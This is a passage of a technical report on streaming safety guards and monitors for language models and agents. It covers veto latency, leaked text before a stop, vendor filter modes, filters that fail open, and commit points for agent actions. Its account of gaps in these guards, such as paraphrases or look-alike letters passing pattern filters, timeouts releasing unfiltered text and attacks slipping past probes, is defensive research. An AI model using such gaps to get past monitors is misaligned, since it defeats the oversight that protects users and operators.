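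$$\text{added delay} = (M-1)\,\max\Big(0,\; D - \frac{n}{v}\Big) + D$$

Here $M$ is the number of pieces, $D$ the time per check, $n$ the number of tokens in a piece and $v$ the model's speed. The last $D$ is the time for the final check, which cannot overlap with writing because the model has already finished.

At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 ms to write a 10-token piece. Each 36 ms check finishes before the next piece is ready, so the only added delay is the 36 ms of the final check. At 320 tokens per second, a piece takes 31.25 ms, and each check overruns by 4.75 ms. The developers report a delay of 102.5 ms at this speed, which equals 14 overruns plus the final check. Their formula includes 15 overruns, which would give 107.25 ms.

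Writing a piece takes as long as checking one at a crossover speed of 10 / 0.036 ≈ 278 tokens per second. Above that speed, checking takes longer than writing, and overlapping the two helps less and less. At 1,000 tokens per second the formula gives 426 ms, not far below the 576 ms of the blocking design. Pieces of 20 tokens would double the crossover speed if the checks took no longer, but the user would wait longer for the first piece.

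The simulation probably underestimates the delay because it uses average lengths and times. Real answers contain short pieces such as "However,", which a model running at 160 tokens per second can write in about 12 ms, before the guard has finished checking the previous piece. If a queue made a single check take 300 ms, the display would freeze for almost a quarter of a second at that speed, but no unapproved text would appear.

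Overlapping matters even more for a guard that checks every token. The smaller generator that Kavumba and colleagues timed would run at about half its normal speed if it had to wait for their largest guard after every token.

### What SentGuard catches

SentGuard's developers built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 full and partial conversations, to teach the guard to judge unfinished answers. Some conversations come from an existing public safety dataset, and language models wrote the others in response to simulated harmful requests. Each is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe, and the unsafe ones are also labeled by kind of harm, from a list of eight.

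To make partial conversations from an unsafe answer, the developers find the first sentence that contains evidence of harm. They label versions that end before that sentence as safe, and versions that end at it or shortly after as unsafe. This should teach the guard to change its verdict when the evidence appears. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, this training raised the share of unsafe answers caught at the first piece from 53.9%, for a version trained only on complete answers, to 83.5% for the full version.

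The developers tested SentGuard on five sets of answers. A false alarm in these tests means the guard flagged a safe answer at any point.

| Test set | Unsafe answers caught at the first piece | Caught within two pieces | False alarms on safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 4.5% |
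| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | about 4.8% |
| Average | 80.1% | 90.5% | 7.4% |

On all five test sets, SentGuard caught more unsafe answers within two pieces than any of the seven other models compared. For example, the token-level guard Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 52.8% on WildGuardTest, though its false-alarm rate of 4.0% was slightly lower than SentGuard's. SentGuard's lead was largest on StreamSafe, but it had trained on answers from the same collection.

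*ADTGuard*, which presents a competing guard, reports a later test that was less favourable to SentGuard. SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream were given additional training on each of five datasets, and SentGuard had the lower F1 score on all five, with 82.9 against 92.8 on one of them. The test used a simplified version of SentGuard's labels, which may have put it at a disadvantage. It also counted an unsafe answer as caught no matter where in the answer the alarm came, so it doesn't contradict the finding that SentGuard fires early, but it casts doubt on whether checking text in sentence-sized pieces makes a guard more accurate.

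On the dataset with the largest gap, the retrained SentGuard scored 92.5 when only its verdict on the complete answer counted. It scored 82.9 when its earlier checks also counted, because those checks raised false alarms.

### Text approved before the harm is apparent

The service shows each piece as soon as the guard approves it, so it can't take a piece back if a later one reveals the harm. On StreamSafe, SentGuard caught 54.6% of unsafe answers at the first piece and another 35.2% at the second. The user would already have seen one piece of the answers caught at the second, and at least two pieces of the remaining 10%.

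Not all of the text released before the alarm was harmful. The test counts pieces from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins, so an alarm at the second piece may not be late. Many StreamSafe answers include the model's reasoning, and if the reasoning starts by restating the request, the first piece may contain nothing to catch. The detection rates therefore measure how often text came out before the alarm, but not how much of it was harmful. SentGuard's developers acknowledge that their buffer doesn't eliminate exposure.

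ADTGuard's developers chose an example to illustrate a success, but some harmful text clearly reached the user. Their guard is a probe that reads the generator's activations and approves every token before the service shows it. A user asked for euphemisms to ridicule someone's weight, and the model wrote a list of taunts in a cheerful tone. The guard's risk score rose as the taunts accumulated but did not cross the threshold until token 105, which was only a formatting mark. By then the service had released four taunts. The guard prevented the other six.

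A buffer large enough for the whole list would have kept all ten taunts from the user. But the guard would then check nearly complete answers, and the user would lose most of the benefit of streaming.

### What a monitor can enforce in theory

Computer scientists had studied the limits of such monitors long before they were used on language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that check each step of a program before the program takes it, and halt the program if the step would break a policy. A security automaton describes the policy as a set of states and the steps that each state allows. Suppose a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every step. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state that allows every step except sending. If the program then tries to send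 a message, the monitor halts it before the message is sent.

Such a monitor cannot see the future, so it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are policies under which nothing that happens later can repair a violation:

$$\neg P(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg P(\tau\sigma) \quad \text{for every continuation } \sigma$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of steps so far, and $P$ is true of a sequence that obeys the policy. A rule that an answer must not contain a certain password is a safety property, but a rule that every drug dose must come with a warning is not, because the next sentence can supply the missing warning. A monitor that can only halt the answer would have to stop it at the dose, since the model might write nothing more.

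Schneider also assumes that the monitor can control the program. No monitor can enforce a limit on how many seconds a user waits, for instance, because it cannot stop time. A guard that reads text after its release similarly lacks control, because it can prevent only later steps.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions, insert new ones, or, in the case of an edit automaton, do both. The paper requires a monitor to ensure that everything an outsider can observe obeys the policy (soundness) and that behaviour that already obeyed it keeps its meaning (transparency).

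An edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if it must pass on each permitted action before it considers the next and the program may act in any order. But if a delay doesn't change the meaning, it can enforce any policy in the framework by suppressing every action until the whole sequence so far obeys the policy, then inserting the suppressed actions again. A buffer does the same with text. Under the rule about drug doses, it would hold the dose until the warning arrived and then show both.

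When a sequence breaks the policy, the automaton outputs the longest prefix that obeys it. That prefix may still include the innocent-looking first steps of the pesticide instructions, if the policy allows those steps on their own. The proof also requires a policy that a computer can decide with certainty, but a guard model's judgement of harm is never certain. Some programs cannot work with the delay because each action depends on the result of the previous one.

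### Withholding the piece that completes a pattern

Frost applies this approach to a policy simple enough to check exactly. The policy is an ordered list of rules, each with two text patterns, and an answer breaks a rule once both patterns have appeared anywhere in it. The filter has to decide before it releases the piece that completes the second pattern, because after that the user has the forbidden combination.

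Holding text back is harder when a pattern must match a whole word. If the text so far ends in "color", the filter cannot determine whether the word is finished or will become "colors". Frost works through a rule that forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" in the same answer. In the table, the second and third pieces each end with a space.

| New piece | Text so far | Contains "color"? | Contains "shape"? | Decision |
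|---|---|---|---|---|
| color | color | Yes, provisionally | No | Release |
| s | colors | No | No | Release |
| color | colors color | Yes, permanently | No | Release |
| shape | colors color shape | Yes, permanently | Yes, provisionally | Withhold |

Frost's filter counts a provisional match when it decides whether to release the current piece, but discards the match if the next character cancels it. If the filter recorded "color" permanently after the first piece, it would later block "colors shape", which breaks no rule. If it ignored provisional matches, it would release "shape" and detect the violation only when the next character arrived.

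Another shortcut is to reread only the last few words along with each new piece. This fails for patterns that allow any amount of text between an opening word and a closing word on the same line, because that text can be longer than the overlap. Frost's filter instead stores how much of each pattern has matched so far, so it doesn't need to reread the text.

By Frost's theorem, this filter makes the same decisions as one that rereads everything, for every policy in the pattern language, every text and every way of cutting the text into pieces. The proof shows, character by character, that the remembered progress always gives the same matches as a fresh search. Both filters then apply the same rules in the same order, so they withhold the same piece.

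The theorem guarantees only that the two filters agree on any given division of the text, and their decision can still depend on where the cuts fall. If "color shapes" arrives in one piece, it passes because "shape" never appears as a whole word, but if a cut falls just before the final "s", both filters block it. Frost's statement that the way a network divides the text becomes irrelevant to the decision therefore goes further than the theorem.

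A program can contain errors even when the proof behind it is correct, so Frost tested two versions of the filter, written in Python and TypeScript, against one that reread everything. The test on the company's own rules had 101,653 cases. For 1,653 of these, Frost took texts known to break a rule and tried every possible position for a single cut, as well as no cut. The other 100,000 used generated texts, including near misses and unusual characters, with random cuts. The filters never disagreed in these cases or in 100,345 more that used a public set of rules.

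Keeping track of progress through the text is usually faster than rereading it. The table gives Frost's median times for checking a whole 16,384-character answer with the Python version on one computer.

| Characters per piece | Filter that remembers progress | Filter that rereads everything |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

With 64-character pieces, the rereading filter goes through about 2.1 million characters, 128 times the length of the answer. It takes only about three times as long because it uses Python's fast built-in search. With 512-character pieces, it rereads much less, and its speed more than makes up for the repetition. A service that releases text every token or two is closer to the first row. At 64 characters per piece, Frost's filter needs about 0.12 ms per piece, far less than SentGuard's 36 ms.

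The guarantee covers only a declared list of text patterns. A paraphrase gets past the filter, and so does a forbidden word with one letter replaced by a look-alike from another alphabet. The company's list has just four families of rules, and Frost did not measure how much harmful text they catch. Frost founded the company that sells the system, and nobody outside the company had repeated the tests when the paper appeared. This matters more for the timings and test results than for the proof, which anyone can check in the paper.

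### What users and operators pay

Most of the waiting comes before the first words appear. A model that writes 20 tokens per second produces its first token after 50 ms but takes half a second to fill a 10-token piece. With a 36 ms check, the user sees nothing for 536 ms. At 160 tokens per second, the wait is about 99 ms instead of 6 ms. Later pieces appear about as fast as the model writes them, but in bursts, and longer pieces mean longer pauses between bursts.

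A service can reduce the unevenness by buffering only the beginning. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a translation system that holds back the first 64 characters, about ten English words, and checks whether the model is repeating its instructions or copying the source text instead of translating it. If the opening passes, the system shows it at once and streams the rest as it is generated. It checks the full text at the end and replaces the translation if it finds a problem. This suits failures that usually show at the start, but it would do little against the pesticide answer, which turns harmful after several paragraphs.

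ADTGuard adds delay throughout the answer, while SentGuard's simulated delay falls almost entirely on the first piece. With a 1,000-token prompt, ADTGuard's first token arrived after 127 ms instead of 104 ms, a difference few users would notice. But its developers did not overlap the checks with generation, so the small delays added up, and a 1,024-token answer took 21.7 s instead of 19.3 s. In SentGuard's simulation, the answer finishes only 36 ms late as long as the guard keeps up.

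SentGuard is also a separate model with 4 billion parameters, and it runs 16 times on an average answer instead of once. Storing its earlier computations would avoid reprocessing the whole answer each time. Lenin and colleagues' guard, which does store them, can check 2,705 tokens per second on one high-end chip when it handles 64 answers at once. Operators of large services would still need many such chips.

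Guards also raise false alarms. SentGuard interrupted an average of 7.4% of safe answers across the test sets, though the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. The rate also depends on how a guard is trained. When ADTGuard's developers labelled every token of a harmful answer as harmful, their guard stopped 29% of safe answers in one test set. When they let the labels rise gradually over the answer, it stopped 8%, but it missed 31 of 533 harmful answers instead of 10.

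SentGuard's published rates also count an "uncertain" verdict as a block. Its developers suggest that an operator could instead keep monitoring when the guard is uncertain, which would reduce false alarms but let more doubtful text through. With a buffer, the service could act much like an edit automaton by holding the doubtful piece, letting the model write the next one, and deciding once the guard has read both. A harmless answer with an ambiguous phrase would then pause briefly instead of ending.

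## Text services in use: response times, documented settings and reported leaks

In SentGuard's simulation, every check took 36 ms. In real services, guards share hardware with other work, are called over a network and pass difficult cases to a second model, so one check can take more than ten times as long as another by the same guard. The amount of text released before a veto also depends on settings, and a single option can turn a gate into a concurrent monitor.

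### How long a verdict takes

Small classifiers are often the fastest guards because they output only a label. LlamaFirewall, a set of security tools for AI agents that Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis say Meta uses in production, includes a classifier called Prompt Guard 2. It checks for attempts to override a model's instructions, not for harmful answers. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* lists response times of 19.3 ms for the version with 22 million parameters and 92.4 ms for the version with 86 million. Both times are for 512 tokens, the most the classifier can process at once, on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For longer texts, Meta's developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting the text and scanning the parts in parallel.

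Other tests of the same classifier gave very different times. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports 9.2 to 9.5 ms on the newer H100. Wizwand's *Inference Latency on Multi-turn Adversarial Defense Latency Benchmark*, a page that collects published results, lists 4 ms for the larger version on an A100, less than a twentieth of Meta's figure. Shorter test inputs may explain part of the gap. A response time reported without an input length therefore doesn't reliably predict how fast a guard will run on other traffic.

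Guard language models tend to be slower. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLiGuard* that most of them write their verdict as text, one token at a time, while their own guard scores all its labels in a single pass. It has 0.3 billion parameters and responds up to 17 times faster than guards with 7 to 27 billion. Its average F1 score on harmful requests is 87.7, against 89.4 for the best of those larger guards. Streaming would reduce the speed advantage because the guard reads in both directions. Later words affect how it represents earlier ones, so it has to reprocess the whole text at every check.

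A language model can still be quick if its verdict is short. *Protect* (2025), a paper on a guard for text, images and audio, reports median times on one H100 of 22 ms for WildGuard and 28 ms for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, with each limited to two output tokens. *RealGuard* (2026) reports average times of 29, 50 and 68 ms for guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that wrote about 15 tokens each.

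Two more guards in the table are useful for their slowest cases. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier that runs on the T4, an older, cheaper processor. *Gate AI* (2026) is a security vendor's report on its own product.

| Guard | Hardware and test inputs | Typical time | Slowest times | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | A100, 512 tokens | 19.3 ms | Not given | Meta, its developer |
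| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | A100, 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | Not given | Meta, its developer |
| Reflex-Guard, logistic regression version | T4, 100 prompts | Median 41 ms | 99th percentile 326 ms | *Reflex-Guard*, its developers |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | H100, 1,024 texts | Median 22 ms | 99th percentile 51 ms, maximum 110 ms | *Protect*, a competitor |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | H100, 1,024 texts | Median 28 ms | 99th percentile 61 ms, maximum 138 ms | *Protect*, a competitor |
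| Gate AI, two stages | The vendor's production hardware | Median 53 ms | 99th percentile 612 ms, maximum 699 ms | *Gate AI*, the vendor |

Reflex-Guard's slowest times include delays outside the classifier, such as data conversion, uneven scheduling on the processor and pauses while the program frees memory. The 99th percentile, 326 ms, depends on only one or two of the 100 prompts, so it is evidence that such delays happen but a poor guide to how often.

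There is less evidence on hosted moderation services, which customers call over a network. Wizwand lists response times of 77 ms for Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and 81 ms for Google's Model Armor, and names an A100 as the hardware for both. Customers can't choose the hardware behind a hosted service, so that entry may describe only the machine that ran the rest of the test. *Gate AI* gives an average of 140 ms for a rival product, Lakera Guard, from published results that range from 51 to 305 ms.

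Many of these times leave out part of the veto latency. For example, *ADTGuard* excludes network communication from its figure of about 2.3 ms per token. None of the times in the table includes the cancellation that follows a verdict.

The amount of text that gets through during these delays depends on the generation speed. Vercel's *GPT OSS Safeguard 120B* gives a median of 389 tokens per second on live traffic through Vercel's gateway, which forwards developers' requests to AI providers. Vercel's *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B* gives 115 tokens per second for a smaller model at one provider. Both models are guards, but they generate text like any other language model. At 389 tokens per second, a model generates 11 tokens in the time Llama Guard 4 takes for its median verdict and 54 in the time it takes for its slowest. It generates 272 tokens during Gate AI's slowest verdict.

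### Why vetoes can take longer than the average check

Gate AI's response times fall into two groups. About 90% of requests need only the first stage and finish within 60 ms. The other 10% go to a second stage, and the 95th percentile is 571 ms. The mean of 104 ms lies between the groups, and almost no requests take close to that time. The vendor measured the system without cold starts or sudden bursts of traffic, which would add delays.

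If only suspicious requests go to the second stage, most harmful requests will be in the slow group. A hold time of 100 ms would then be long enough for 90% of checks but too short for most vetoes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's current design for blocking chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The design succeeds a system that Anthropic introduced in 2025. A probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the decision to refuse depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

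Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Every refusal therefore had to wait for the second stage. If the second stage took 200 ms and the probe took no time, the average check would take 11 ms, but every veto would take 200 ms. An operator who used the average as the veto latency would underestimate it by a factor of 18.

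Google's design can avoid some of this delay. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The probe accepts requests with low scores, blocks those with very high scores and passes the rest to a language model, so it can veto clearly harmful requests quickly. In one version, the language model handled 8% of cases, and the combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the difference was uncertain.

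Kramár and colleagues studied only requests, and say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. A check on requests alone would not catch the pesticide answer, which follows a harmless question.

### Cheap probes can still cause delays

Both companies chose probes largely because they need little computing power. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power of a language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small language model needs about 8 billion. Their complete two-stage system uses 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous system. These figures don't measure response time.

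Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and checks whether Reflection AI's model Beam is helping with cyberattacks. In their test, Beam ran on four NVIDIA B300 processors, and the receiving program released each token only after the probe had scored it.

With 64 users at once and the probe on one of those four processors, the median wait for the first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 ms, and total output fell by 4.8%. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, total output fell by only 0.6%, but the setup used 25% more hardware, so output per processor was about 20% lower than without the probe.

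Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on Beam found by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. An estimated 8.27% of attempts succeeded before monitoring, and 0.56% both succeeded and escaped the probe. The researchers counted an attack as blocked even if the probe flagged it only at the end of the response, but most alarms came before the answer began. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour.

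Cunningham and colleagues similarly counted an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, which they note may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Their probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so a single odd token doesn't stop an answer. In training, the average covered 16 tokens, which probably lengthens the evidence delay.

### Guards that reason before deciding

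Some guards take much longer because they write out their reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy the developer has written and reason about whether a text breaks it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model fits on a single H100, and the smaller one is for developers who need a faster response.

For the larger model, Vercel's median wait for the first token is 0.3 s. If the model writes 200 tokens to reach its verdict, the rest take another 0.5 s at 389 tokens per second, so the verdict arrives after about 0.8 s. At the one provider with a listed speed for the smaller model, the wait is 0.5 s and the speed is 115 tokens per second, so the same output takes 2.2 s. How a provider runs a model can affect the delay more than the model's size does.

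A generator running at 389 tokens per second would write about 870 more tokens in those 2.2 s. Few operators would want to run such a check on every piece of a stream. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI says that the model can be "time and compute-intensive". OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, examines. In some cases, it also uses concurrent monitoring, running Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, while keeping the ability to intervene.

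A guard that explains its verdict can save time by giving the verdict first. One version of *Protect* writes the label before the explanation, and the service acts on the label immediately. For text, the median time to the label was 65 ms, against 653 ms for the whole response. Another version reasons first, which delays the label, and it was slightly less accurate on some kinds of harm. *RealGuard* offers a readable explanation as a separate step that adds 218 to 245 ms, which an operator can postpone until after the veto.

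### What the streaming settings do

A service's documentation describes what its filter should do, which may differ from what it does under heavy load. It is still the best evidence of whether the service holds text until the filter has checked it.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* says that the default filter buffers a piece of the answer, checks it and releases it if it passes. Customers can instead choose the asynchronous filter, which shows every token immediately and checks the text in the background. Microsoft guarantees the signal to stop "within a ~1,000-character window" of the text that breaks the policy.

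AWS gives customers a similar choice for its Bedrock service, with buffering as the default. The alternative, asynchronous mode, cannot mask sensitive information such as a phone number, because the original may already be on the user's screen. According to AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*, developers can set the mode in a request, so two applications on the same service can differ in what they let out, and an audit of one would not cover the other.

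NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails collects tokens into chunks and checks each chunk. *Stream Smarter and Safer*, an NVIDIA article, recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting hallucinations, and 128 for a quicker response. With the option "stream_first", users see the tokens while a chunk fills up, and NVIDIA warns that they may already have received objectionable text by the time a chunk fails the check. The same article also presents chunk-by-chunk checking as a way to keep unsafe partial output from users, but it can do this only if the developer turns the option off.

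Kong sells a gateway that sits between an application and its AI model and can send text to AWS for checking. The example setting in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* collects 50 tokens for each check. The policy checks only requests by default, so a developer who wants to catch harmful answers has to change the setting.

| Service and setting | Does text wait for a verdict? | Other documented details |
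|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default | Yes, in chunks | Returns an error instead of a harmful chunk |
| Microsoft, asynchronous filter | No | Stop signal within about 1,000 characters |
| AWS, synchronous (default) | Yes, one or more chunks at a time | Adds some delay to each chunk |
| AWS, asynchronous | No | Cannot mask sensitive information |
| Claude's API | Partial text can appear before a veto | Always on; ends the stream with a refusal marker |
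| NeMo Guardrails with "stream_first" | No | Example chunk of 200 tokens, plus 50 of context |
| Kong's gateway with AWS | Collects tokens for each check | Checks only requests by default |

Anthropic's page on refusals gives no window or chunk size for Claude's API, so readers can't tell from it how much text can appear before a veto. A refusal arrives as an ordinary successful response, so an operator who watches only the error rate would not notice vetoes. The application can be set to send the refused request to another Claude model, but it still has to handle the partial text from the first.

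The table converts the sizes to seconds so they are easier to compare, using Vercel's two median speeds and, for a faster service, 1,000 tokens per second. By a common rule of thumb, a token of English is about four characters, so 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens.

| Window or chunk | Tokens | Seconds at 115 tokens per second | Seconds at 389 | Seconds at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong, example | 50 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
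| NVIDIA, small chunk | 128 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| NVIDIA, example | 200 | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Microsoft, asynchronous window | About 250 | 2.17 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Most of these times are much longer than the 28 ms Llama Guard 4 typically takes to return a verdict. In NVIDIA's example configuration, waiting for a chunk to fill exposes about 100 tokens on average. At 389 tokens per second, a 28 ms check exposes 11 more, and a guard twice as fast would reduce that by 5 or 6. Using 128-token chunks would reduce average exposure by 36 tokens but require more checks, and NVIDIA warns that a guard checking small chunks can miss violations that span several of them.

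### Text that appears before the filter stops it

Microsoft's documentation includes a recorded example of a late stop. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model begins to write with the asynchronous filter on. The filter's first verdict on the answer covers characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt. It identifies protected material, and the stream stops. By then the service had sent at least 991 characters of the answer, roughly the whole window that Microsoft allows itself.

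The recording dates from November 2023 and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may not reflect today's response times. Microsoft chose the example, so it is good evidence that the filter can leak this much text, but not of how often this happens.

In a second recording, of a harmless answer about colour that runs to about 530 characters, the filter's last verdict arrives after the message that marks the answer as finished. A user might therefore receive all of a short answer that breaks the policy before the filter reacts. An application that takes the end of the answer to mean it has passed the filter could save or forward the text before the last verdict arrives.

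When Zarfati (2023) announced the asynchronous filter in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, customers had to apply for approval, and Microsoft limited it to uses such as summarising and writing assistance. By April 2026, all customers could use it, according to a copy of Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Microsoft still recommends the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing.

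Some developers switch to the asynchronous filter for speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for users of a programming toolkit, describes streaming from Azure as slow and in big chunks, and reports that some users have solved this by turning on the asynchronous filter. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how many services have made the change, but it shows that a delay meant to protect users can look like a fault to the developer, who can remove it with one setting.

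Microsoft advises developers who use the asynchronous filter to delete text from the screen once the stop signal arrives. At 115 tokens per second, the model fills Microsoft's 250-token window in 2.2 s. If the application deletes the text as soon as the signal arrives, someone who reads 240 words a minute will have read about nine words of it, or fewer than three at 389 tokens per second. Without deletion, the reader can read the whole window, about 180 words.

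With people as readers, the code that clears the screen can therefore matter more than the speed of the filter.

A late stop can also have legal consequences. Microsoft promises to cover some copyright claims against its customers, but warns that this may not include protected material the filter flags only after the text has gone out. A customer who chooses the faster mode may therefore have to pay for a leak like the one in the "Hey Jude" example.

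### When the filter fails or runs out of time

If Microsoft's filter fails or times out before it finishes checking, the request completes unfiltered. The response looks successful, so the application has to check for the error code "content_filter_error" and decide whether to show the text. Microsoft's example is a request that does not use streaming.

Harmful text released this way counts as a miss, not a late veto, because the service has stopped the check and no veto will follow. Without a veto, there is also no stop signal to trigger clearing the screen. If the service released the text at the time limit but let the check continue, a veto could still follow and would count as late.

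Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter recognises 95% of harmful answers when it works, and fails on one request in 200. The leak probability for harmful answers then rises from 5% to about 5.5%. Such failures hardly matter if they are spread evenly, but they tend to cluster, and during an outage every harmful answer gets through. Someone who could send the same request repeatedly would need only about 200 attempts, on average, to get an unfiltered answer.

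Two-stage guards need a carefully chosen time limit. If a service gave Gate AI 100 ms and then released the text, it would abandon the roughly 10% of checks that needed the second stage. A limit of 700 ms would have been enough for every check the vendor recorded. The longer limit would not add any delay for most users, because nine checks in ten finish within 60 ms.

A service can also withhold the text when the filter fails. This keeps unchecked text from reaching users, but the whole service then goes down whenever the filter does. AWS's page on streaming modes, Anthropic's page on refusals, NVIDIA's article and Kong's policy page do not cover filter failures, so a customer would have to ask the provider or test the service.

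There is little public evidence on how often filters fail. A developer reported on Microsoft Tech Community, a customer forum, that the filter result was always "content_filter_error". The developer had created a blocklist for a Cantonese term for self-harm, and it worked on requests. One post can show that a customer got this error, but not what caused it or how common it is.

A customer's own settings can have the same effect as a failed filter. Kong's gateway has an option that logs violations without blocking anything, so that developers can check for false alarms before they enforce new rules. While this option is on, users receive every harmful answer, even those the guard detects. All of these answers are misses under the definition used here, because the guard never issued a veto.

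### Live voice

Speech is harder to take back than text. An application can delete a sentence from the screen before anyone reads it, but listeners hear each word as it plays. But speech is also slow, which can give the monitor more time.

The time available to veto a spoken answer depends on whether the service generates the text or the sound first. Some voice assistants write a text answer and then turn it into speech. At 115 tokens per second, a model writes a 40-word sentence in about half a second, but a voice speaking 150 words a minute takes 16 s to read it out. The twentieth word plays almost 8 s after the model has written it. Playback therefore acts as a hold time that grows through the sentence, and in this example it becomes long enough even for the reasoning guard that took 2.2 s. The first few words play almost immediately, which leaves little time to check them. To block later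 words, the service must be able to discard sound that is already waiting on the user's device.

Other models produce speech directly. If the monitor reads a transcript that a separate program makes from the audio, the transcript can lag behind what the listener hears. With a lag of 1 s and a speaking rate of 2.5 words per second, the listener is two or three words ahead when the monitor starts its check. This lag counts toward the veto latency because the evidence was in the audio before it reached the transcript.

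A guard can also judge audio directly. *Protect* reports a median of 105 ms from submitting a recording to receiving the label, with a 99th percentile of 381 ms and a maximum of 411 ms. For text, the same version of the guard had a median of 65 ms and a 99th percentile of 77 ms. At a speaking rate of 2.5 words per second, the slowest audio label took about as long as one spoken word. But the tests used complete recordings, so these times exclude the wait for enough speech to judge, which a live monitor would also have.

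The guard was also less accurate on audio. Its F1 score fell from 74.7 on text to 50.9 on audio for privacy violations, and from 79.6 to 74.3 for toxic language. For privacy violations, misses and false alarms may therefore matter more than the extra milliseconds.

After a monitor vetoes a voice agent's output, the agent still has to stop speaking. The three voice agents that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested took between 344 and 1,242 ms to fall silent when someone interrupted them, enough time for one to three more words. That includes the time to notice the interruption, which a veto from the service itself would not need, but stopping the speech could still take longer than judging it.

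Microsoft says that the content filter in its Azure service does not apply to the requests or output of audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A developer who builds a voice assistant from Whisper and a text model therefore has to rely on the text model's filter or add another check.

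## Agents: stopping an action before it takes effect

If a monitor vetoes a text answer late, some harmful words reach the screen. During the same delay, an agent can delete a database or send an email. But agents are easier to stop in one respect, because an action has a definite start and software can hold it there until the monitor decides.

### Where an agent's action commits

An agent works in a loop:

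1. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a tool call. The call names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the recipient and text of an email.
2. Ordinary software reads the call and runs the tool.
3. The software passes the result back to the model, which writes another call or finishes.

When an agent writes a call to send an email, nothing changes outside the model until the call is executed. A monitor placed just before execution can therefore inspect the complete call before it has any effect. The call may still not contain enough evidence to judge the action. For example, a command to delete a folder called "backup_old" looks the same whether the folder is a spare copy or the only one.

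The commit point depends on the tool:

| Action | Commit point | What someone can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | The program saves the new contents | Restore the old version, if one exists and no other program has already used the new one |
| Deleting database records | The database makes the change permanent, which many tools do after every command | Restore a backup, which may lack recent changes |
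| Making a payment | The payment provider accepts an instruction that the sender can't cancel | Ask for a refund |
| Sending an email | The message leaves for the recipient's server | Send a correction |

An operator can delay when some actions take effect. A database can group several commands into a transaction and discard them all if nobody confirms it. A mail program can wait 30 seconds before sending, which gives the user time to cancel.

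### A fast command against a slow review

Suppose an agent runs a command that deletes a table of customer records in 200 ms, and a reviewer needs two seconds to recognise the mistake.

| Time | Review runs alongside the command | Command waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The command and the review start | The review starts |
| 0.2 s | The command finishes and the records are gone | The records are intact |
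| 2.0 s | The reviewer blocks the command, 1.8 s too late | The reviewer blocks the command in time |

Making the reviewer five times as fast would not save the records, since the verdict would still come 0.2 s late. Requiring approval saves them at any reviewing speed, but legitimate commands take 2.2 s instead of 0.2 s. An agent that makes 50 such calls takes 100 s longer. If the software sends only one call in ten to the reviewer, the extra wait falls to 10 s, but the other nine in ten run unchecked.

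Reviewing an action while it runs works better when the action is slow. An agent deleting 3,000 emails at ten per second takes five minutes, so a veto that takes effect after two seconds limits the loss to about 20 emails, provided it can interrupt a running command.

### Checks in current agent products

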